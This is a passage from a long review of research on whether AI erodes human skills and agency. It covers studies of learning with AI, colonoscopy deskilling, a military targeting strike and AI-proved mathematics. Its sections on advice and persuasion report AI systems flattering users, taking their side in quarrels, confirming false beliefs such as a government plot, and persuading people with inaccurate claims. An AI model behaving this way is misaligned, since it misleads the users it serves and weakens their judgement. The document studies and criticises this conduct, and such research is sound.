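Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Groups that relied on it to write or repair their code, and made little effort to understand the result, averaged between 24% and 39%. Three people who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, and two who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions to understand it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, some with only two to four people, and the programmers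 chose their own way of working. The more curious ones may have asked better questions and would perhaps have learned more anyway.

The experiment nearly failed because some programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In an early trial run, 35% did so, and after clearer warnings about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

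### When AI tutors help

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence in November 2026. One of the largest successes they include is a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's AI tutor in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The pupils worked in pairs on goals the teacher set, and discussed the work as a class. Their maths scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with ordinary teaching. Stronger pupils gained more, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

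AI can sometimes help students learn without a teacher guiding its use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Supervisors watched the sessions so that nobody in the comparison group could use AI. The students then took tests without AI, both immediately and a week later. In the March version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes estimated that AI raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations and found that the gain remained a week later. The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information.

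Many trials found no benefit. When Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for almost 7,000 American pupils, the pupils answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. In England, Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 to study two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, although pupils preferred the chatbot.

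Cao and colleagues found that 199 American college students learned more when they received the answer and an explanation straight away than when they had to work through encouragement and hints first. A clear explanation can evidently teach more than a vague hint, so AI shouldn't necessarily withhold answers, as the tutor in Turkey did. That tutor also had the advantage of correct solutions from teachers, and the Turkish experiment can't separate their effect from that of the rule against giving them away.

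Walker and colleagues think AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps or harms consistently. That is probably the best summary available, and it fits the abacus and the calculator better than a blanket warning about AI does. But in most of these studies the students chose how to use the AI, so nobody has firmly established that the type of use causes the difference.

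Barcaui had 85 business students in Brazil prepare a presentation using either ChatGPT or traditional sources, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower. They had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have learned less because they studied less. Whether this explains the result hardly matters for the erosion claim, because people use ChatGPT mainly to save time.

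### Giving up sooner

AI might also change how hard people try. Grace Liu's team tested this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for about 15 minutes. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the problem and, for fractions, the answer. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three questions. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

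| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The figures in the top row are misleading. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people with AI could solve those problems without knowing how to do fractions. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so they were comparing an AI group of mixed ability with a group without AI that had lost its weakest members.

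Liu and colleagues fixed this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment, the smallest of the three, found a significant difference in both. The finding that people do worse after losing the AI is therefore fairly secure, but the claim in the paper's title that they give up sooner is less certain.

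In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. This gap may not be further evidence that the way people use AI matters, because those who asked for hints may have been better or keener to begin with. That was probably true of the people who had AI and ignored it, even though a short test at the start had found no significant difference. They solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had AI, and ignoring it can't have improved their skill.

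Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up. Getting answers in seconds could make normal work feel slow, and people who never work alone may not find out what they can do. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Participants were also paid the same few dollars regardless of how well they did, so someone who skipped a fraction problem just after losing the AI's help might still persist with a tax form or a difficult book. And because the test came immediately, nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

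### Remembering less

People tend to remember less of what they expect a tool to store for them. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and two other psychologists, attributes this partly to effort, since people study less carefully when they know they can look something up. The review describes an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people researched a topic with either Google or AI, then wrote advice for a friend from memory. The AI users spent less time on their research and learned less, and their advice was shorter and less helpful. With Google, they would have had to open several pages and put the information together themselves.

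A much more famous study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its 55 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. According to Walker and colleagues, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote anything from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. Each group had about 18 people, so that was roughly 15 ChatGPT users and two people in each of the other groups. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it isn't very surprising, because people seldom remember sentences they didn't write.

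The study's broader suggestion, that using ChatGPT leaves people less able to think without it, has much weaker support. To test it, the researchers swapped the tools in a final session, so that people who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and vice versa. Only 18 people took part, about nine in each direction. Liu and colleagues, who share this concern, cite the study's small sample as a reason to run larger experiments.

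Kosmyna's team also recorded electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and found weaker links between brain regions in people using ChatGPT. The recordings suggest that people did less mental work while ChatGPT was writing, as expected, but they don't show damage. Someone in a lift uses their leg muscles less than someone on the stairs, but that doesn't mean their legs have wasted away. Lower brain activity can even be a sign of skill, because practised people often need less effort. To show that people had lost an ability, the researchers would need to find that they later performed worse without help, in a group much larger than nine.

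### Do skills that people already have fade?

There is much less evidence that using AI makes people lose skills they already have than that it keeps them from learning new ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after working with AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot adenomas. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations, so they may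 have missed growths in about 39 patients that they would previously have caught.

This result is especially worrying because missed adenomas can kill people. It also involves narrow AI in the strictest sense, a program that only looks for growths in the bowel. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign centres to use AI, so the fall may reflect other changes between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

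Cash and colleagues note that after the AI arrived, patients were chosen at random to be examined with it. This makes it less likely that doctors reserved the AI for difficult or easy cases, but it can't rule out a change that affected everyone.

The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reported that the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, and each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Part of this pattern could be luck, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

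It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Somebody who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. According to Scientific American, the researchers think that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. Perhaps the doctors had got used to AI highlighting growths, and watched the screen less closely without it. For a patient whose adenoma is missed, inattention is as bad as lost skill, but it might pass after a week or two of working without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

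If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some trials may also exaggerate its benefit. When the same doctors examine some patients with AI and some without, a decline in their unaided skill makes the AI look better, even if its own performance stays the same. A fairer comparison would use doctors who had never worked with AI.

If the Polish result holds up, it is a problem for Krakauer's view that people can often keep a skill they mastered before they got the tool. The doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, and their detection rate still fell.

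### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues think AI puts particular skills at risk but may leave basic mental abilities mostly intact. By skills they mean things people learn to do, such as arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic abilities are general capacities that skills depend on, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). For example, a driver who gets lost without her satnav may still follow a complicated conversation as well as ever.

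Cash and colleagues draw their main evidence from brain-training games and similar programmes. People who train on a memory task get better at that task but improve very little at anything else. Cash and colleagues argue that if years of research have found no reliable way to raise basic abilities through practice, a lack of practice may not lower them much either.

This is plausible, but less mental exercise could do harm even if more does little good. Extra sleep, for example, does little for someone who already sleeps well, but losing sleep still harms them. Adults in training studies already use their attention and memory all day, so these studies can't show what happens to people who use them much less. Cash and colleagues also mention that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. If school makes children slightly better at thinking in general, children who hand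 over ten years of schoolwork to AI might miss out on some of that benefit. The review doesn't settle this question, or whether early childhood is an especially risky time.

If Cash and colleagues are right, AI won't make people stupid in the sense of the review's title, which rules out the most extreme version of the erosion claim. Their conclusion is less reassuring about general-purpose AI, which can take over many skills at once. A person with an excellent working memory who has never learned to judge evidence can still be fooled easily.

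### From experiments to humanity

The erosion claim is about whole societies over decades, a far larger scale than the research covers. Walker and colleagues found only 52 studies that could properly test cause and effect, out of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Most of the rest were not experiments. In the latest batch of 868 papers, only 201 used a randomised trial or a similar design, and 32 of those were strong enough to include. The reviewers drew mostly on preprints and used a language model for the first round of sorting, so they may have missed some good work. Most of the newer studies involve college students, who had largely learned to read, write and calculate before chatbots existed.

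Nearly all the tests took place within a week of the learning. Barcaui waited 45 days, which is unusually long but still far shorter than a school career. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether gains from AI last. It doesn't yet show whether the losses last either.

The closest thing to population data comes from Rismanchian and colleagues, who analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths platform. They compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. In later supervised tests, their odds of getting these problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who would have got 80% right would instead get about 75%.

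This study's size and supervised tests make it more convincing than a survey. But the researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and students may have changed in other ways that affected one kind of problem more than the other. The data also cover only maths on one platform, though Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same thing might be happening "in writing, science, everything".

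None of these studies measured what happens when people go back to practising, though how serious the harm is could depend on it. People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. The Turkish pupils who had used the chatbot might have caught up after another hour with their textbooks. Researchers could test this quite cheaply. Hospitals like those in Poland could switch off the AI for three months and see if the doctors' detection rate recovered. Schools could let pupils who had practised with a chatbot practise again without one before a second exam.

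If skills recover that easily, lasting loss would depend on whether people have a reason to practise again. Institutions can sometimes give them one. Bastani and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to rely less on autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed. Nobody has yet worked out how often a doctor or programmer would need to work without AI to protect their skills in the same way.

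## What do studies show about choice and belief?

People can keep all their skills and still stop deciding things for themselves. A woman who writes well may let a chatbot write every message to her sister, or ask it whether she is a good mother and believe whatever it replies. The erosion claim covers this loss of agency as well as of skill. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots can change what people believe and how they see a quarrel, at least for a while, but it is much less clear whether people who use AI are becoming less able to run their own lives.

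### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for this loss in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

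The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub, press her into caring more about jobs than wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her views. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values, so a sailor who has GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered. Deference doesn't count by itself either, since people often have good reason to defer to a doctor.

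The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated a conversation "severe" for false beliefs if, for example, Claude told a user that he was right about a government plot.

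Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The raters found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software.

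Rare patterns can still affect many people. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a pattern found in one conversation in a thousand occurs in 100,000 of them. The number of people affected may be smaller, because one troubled user may account for dozens of those conversations.

The exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate". But the study could also miss a lot of harm, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret taking its advice.

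It is also hard to tell how much of the harm Claude caused. In the typical case of a false belief, the user arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and then built on Claude's confirmation. Some of these users would have found encouragement elsewhere, perhaps from a friend or an internet forum.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values were rated far below average. People evidently notice when a message they didn't really mean upsets someone they love, but they can't tell that a belief is false from how it feels to hold it. Similarly, the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't realize that they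 had learned less.

Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by giving 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in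 the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see what such advice does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Chance decided whether the AI took their side or criticised them. These are the differences between people whose side it took and people it criticised:

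| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Yet participants rated the supportive replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice after reading them. Some called the AI that supported them "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less if they thought AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

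The experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left one out partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions right after the advice, and nobody knows how many participants later made up with the other person. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right.

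A sycophantic adviser's agreement is not evidence that someone is right, even when they are. If two sisters fall out over their mother's care and each asks a sycophantic chatbot who is to blame, it will tell each that the other is. People usually ask for advice because they might be missing something, but Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

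Companies could make this worse by training models on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues took a system that Anthropic uses to score replies during training and tested it on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring replies didn't much change how often the model did this, which suggests that Anthropic's training neither strongly rewards the habit nor does much to remove it.

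### Do assistants leave the decision to the user?

An assistant can also support people's agency, for example by asking what they want before it answers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six such behaviours. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another marked the replies.

| Behaviour | Situation in the test | Average score |
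| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks clarifying questions | The request leaves out something crucial | 24% |
| Respects the user's values | The user has an odd preference that costs them something | 42% |
| Corrects misinformation | The user's message contains one false claim | 40% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | The user asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourages learning | The user wants guidance without the answer | 34% |
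| Keeps social boundaries | The user proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Models from the same company sometimes scored very differently. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. Newer models did better at asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the four newest scored between 62% and 81%. Developers can therefore make a model support people's choices, but models don't automatically get better at this as they become more capable.

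Some of the scores depend on a debatable idea of agency. In the test on values, a user might care more about whether a company's name is a palindrome than about the salary it offers. A model loses marks for steering the user towards the salary, though a good friend might do the same. In the test on important decisions, a model loses marks for choosing on behalf of a user who has explicitly asked it to, even though delegating a decision can be a choice too. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these disagreements and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The tests also cover only single replies to imaginary users, so they can't show how talking to an assistant for months affects a real person.

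### Changing minds with facts, true and false

Chatbots can also change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, in which the AI tried to persuade them. A comparison group had no such conversation.

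The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to each person, a common worry about AI propaganda, added less than one point in these experiments. Telling the AI to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

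Many of the facts were wrong. Across all the experiments, AI checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had tested these checkers against professional fact-checkers. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or roughly six or seven, were inaccurate. The average was about six claims per conversation, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

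Falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They think the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. In principle, a developer might build a chatbot that persuades people with many true claims, though the training that made models more persuasive in these experiments usually made them less accurate.

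The size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether someone has lost any agency. Suppose a chatbot persuades a voter to support a new tram line by showing her an accurate traffic survey. She can check the survey, weigh it against what she cares about, and change her mind again if it turns out to be out of date. She has used her own judgement and is better placed to choose than before. If the chatbot had invented the survey or won her over with flattery, she might have ended up with the same opinion, but the chatbot would have bypassed her judgement, and she would have no reliable way of noticing if the opinion was wrong.

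Most real persuasion falls between these cases. Nobody can check twenty-two claims in a short conversation, so the listener has to take most of them on trust, even though the conversation may look like an appeal to reason. This is a problem even if all the claims are true, since the AI may have picked only the facts that favour its side.

AI can also bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024) that conversations with AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. Sturgeon and colleagues cite this as a sign that language models can substantially weaken beliefs that many people had considered almost impossible to change. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only damage judgement. Someone who gives up a false belief after seeing good evidence gains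 agency, because she can now act on the world as it is. But if she gave it up only because she trusts the chatbot, another chatbot might persuade her of something false just as easily.

AI may now be more persuasive than any human a person is likely to argue with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI could persuade people more than the experts did. The British participants were paid to take part, though, and few people would choose to argue with an AI about housing policy for nine minutes in their free time. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and those conversations can change their views even if nobody intended to persuade them.

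### The strike on a school in Minab

Deferring to a machine's advice in war can kill people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports put it as high as 180.

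US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence, to choose targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many teams could work at once.

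Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school as a target. Some headlines overstate AI's role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials also blamed old satellite images and staff cuts, making AI only one of several causes they named.

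Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* instead traces the mistake to a military intelligence database that still listed the building as a military facility after it had become a school. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November, so AI's role in the strike was still unresolved.

These accounts are compatible, since the database could have been wrong, Maven could have passed on the error, and the people in charge could have approved the target without a proper check. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision, but that person may still have approved whatever the system recommended. The important questions are whether a check would have caught the mistake and whether anyone had time to make one. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that military staff have very little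 time to review the targets such systems propose.

If over-reliance did contribute, Minab would be a terrible example of why Daniel Dennett warned against ceding authority to machines that don't understand what they are doing. But people make similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew.

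One case couldn't show that people generally defer too much to AI, even if everyone agreed about its causes. Minab is famous because so many children died there, but the public rarely hears about a strike that an officer cancelled after questioning the software, or after a correct warning from it. To find out whether AI makes these decisions worse, researchers would have to compare how often similar strikes go wrong with and without it.

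*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) looks beyond a single strike and finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This undermines the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians. It doesn't show that deference to AI caused the extra deaths, because deaths could also rise if an army attacks more targets. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, the military can't tell whether its AI tools are making such mistakes more or less common.

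## What changes for both claims as AI becomes more capable?

Daniel Dennett complained that people were giving clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. Many machines are now much more capable than he expected. By late 2026, general-purpose AI could out-argue champion debaters and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This weakens Dennett's complaint, but it also gives people better reasons to hand over their work and stop practising the skills it requires. It also brings the two dangers closer together, because machines that can do nearly everything people do might leave people powerless without attempting a takeover.

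### Competent machines are harder to refuse

As AI improves, fewer cases count as over-reliance. A patient who trusts a chatbot over her doctor is relying on it too much if it is wrong half the time, but perhaps not if it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

Dennett's complaint doesn't disappear, because AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, still failed at much of its researchers' ordinary work. Someone who has read that a model proved a famous theorem may also trust it to choose between job applicants, though the proof is weak evidence that it can judge them well.

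A competent AI adviser also raises the question of whether it serves its users' interests, which hardly comes up with a satnav. A sycophantic chatbot may be capable of giving good advice and still tell users what they like to hear. This is a mild case of misalignment, the same fault that the extinction claim depends on. An AI's goals matter more as people come to rely on its competence.

The worry about losing skills gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose a doctor checks 20 AI-written scan reports a day. If one report in ten contains a mistake, she sees about two mistakes a day and stays in practice at spotting them. If one in a thousand does, she sees one about every ten working weeks. She then gets little practice, and her hospital has less reason to pay her to look for mistakes, even though the remaining ones may be the hardest to spot.

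### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics shows what can happen when AI overtakes experts, because a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just good at disproving false conjectures.

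On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to check that the formal version of a problem matches what mathematicians meant, because Lean can't.

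The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people had so far worked through hardly any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards for as long as he had known her. She told him the proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics" and cited earlier results by name without much explanation.

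In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 600 days.

People can catch up, though, as they mostly have with the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, which send each point of a space to another point. It says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place. In 2026, people using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

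The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The counterexample is very quick to verify, but at first it looked to him like "a massive miracle". The test for neighbouring points involves calculating another polynomial, and up to 1,329 of its coefficients must all be zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so nobody was likely to find the counterexample by trying formulas at random.

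The explanation Tao gives, which people worked out after the discovery, starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, A, B and C, so it could have come from A times BC, B times AC, or C times AB. These three different inputs give the same output, so the map breaks the second half of the conjecture. But if A shares no root with BC, a small change to the inputs can't turn one of these pairs into another, so neighbouring inputs never give the same output.

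The remaining difficulty is that the inputs form a five-dimensional space. A counterexample in three dimensions requires cutting this space down to a piece equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that a particular cut does this, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the formula directly and found simple properties that account for which terms appear in it, but not for their coefficients.

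The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture took less time to understand. The conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it using a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he hadn't yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because Lean had checked it and human experts had read and understood it.

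Four researchers had already written a guide to the proof, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise the proof around four main steps, connect each to earlier work by people, and accept a numerically weaker result than the original to make the key ideas easier to see. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm some of his calculations. In these cases AI helped people understand what AI had found, much as David Krakauer hoped a complementary tool would.

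The ideas in AI solutions are sometimes familiar to mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different.

People therefore still understand mathematics, but they now understand a smaller share of what is proved. If every result in the October release took four people three weeks to digest, about 1,500 mathematicians could clear the backlog in three weeks, and the world has many more than that. But another batch might arrive before they finished, and they would spend those weeks explaining a machine's results when universities mostly reward people for producing their own.

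### Who will learn to understand them?

Many of the people who might do this work are thinking of leaving. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT report that about 70% of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

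DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that more than three quarters of respondents were losing their drive to do research because AI was moving so fast. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. Yet over 60% of the users paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech thinks they paid mostly because they were afraid of falling behind. Dennett described this pressure. Once everyone else has a tool, even people who would rather work without it find it hard to refuse.

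Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, sees the answers as signs of a dying field, but they may overstate the problem. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured what people expected to do, and many graduate students think about leaving without doing so. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before the October release, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled after that, so the answers may understate how people feel now.

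The loss matters more if human understanding is the point of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues that humans can't achieve the goals of mathematics, whatever they are, unless people have ample opportunity to study it. Someone who cares only about the number of true theorems could logically give all the money to machines, but Aougab defines mathematics as a human practice, so under that definition the policy would end it.

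In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful. They expect mathematicians to compete less over who proved what and spend more time interpreting AI's results, judging what is worth pursuing and explaining it to others. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams in hiring and training, since a paper is no longer decisive evidence that its author can do mathematics. That would give students a reason to understand a proof even when they could ask a model to write one.

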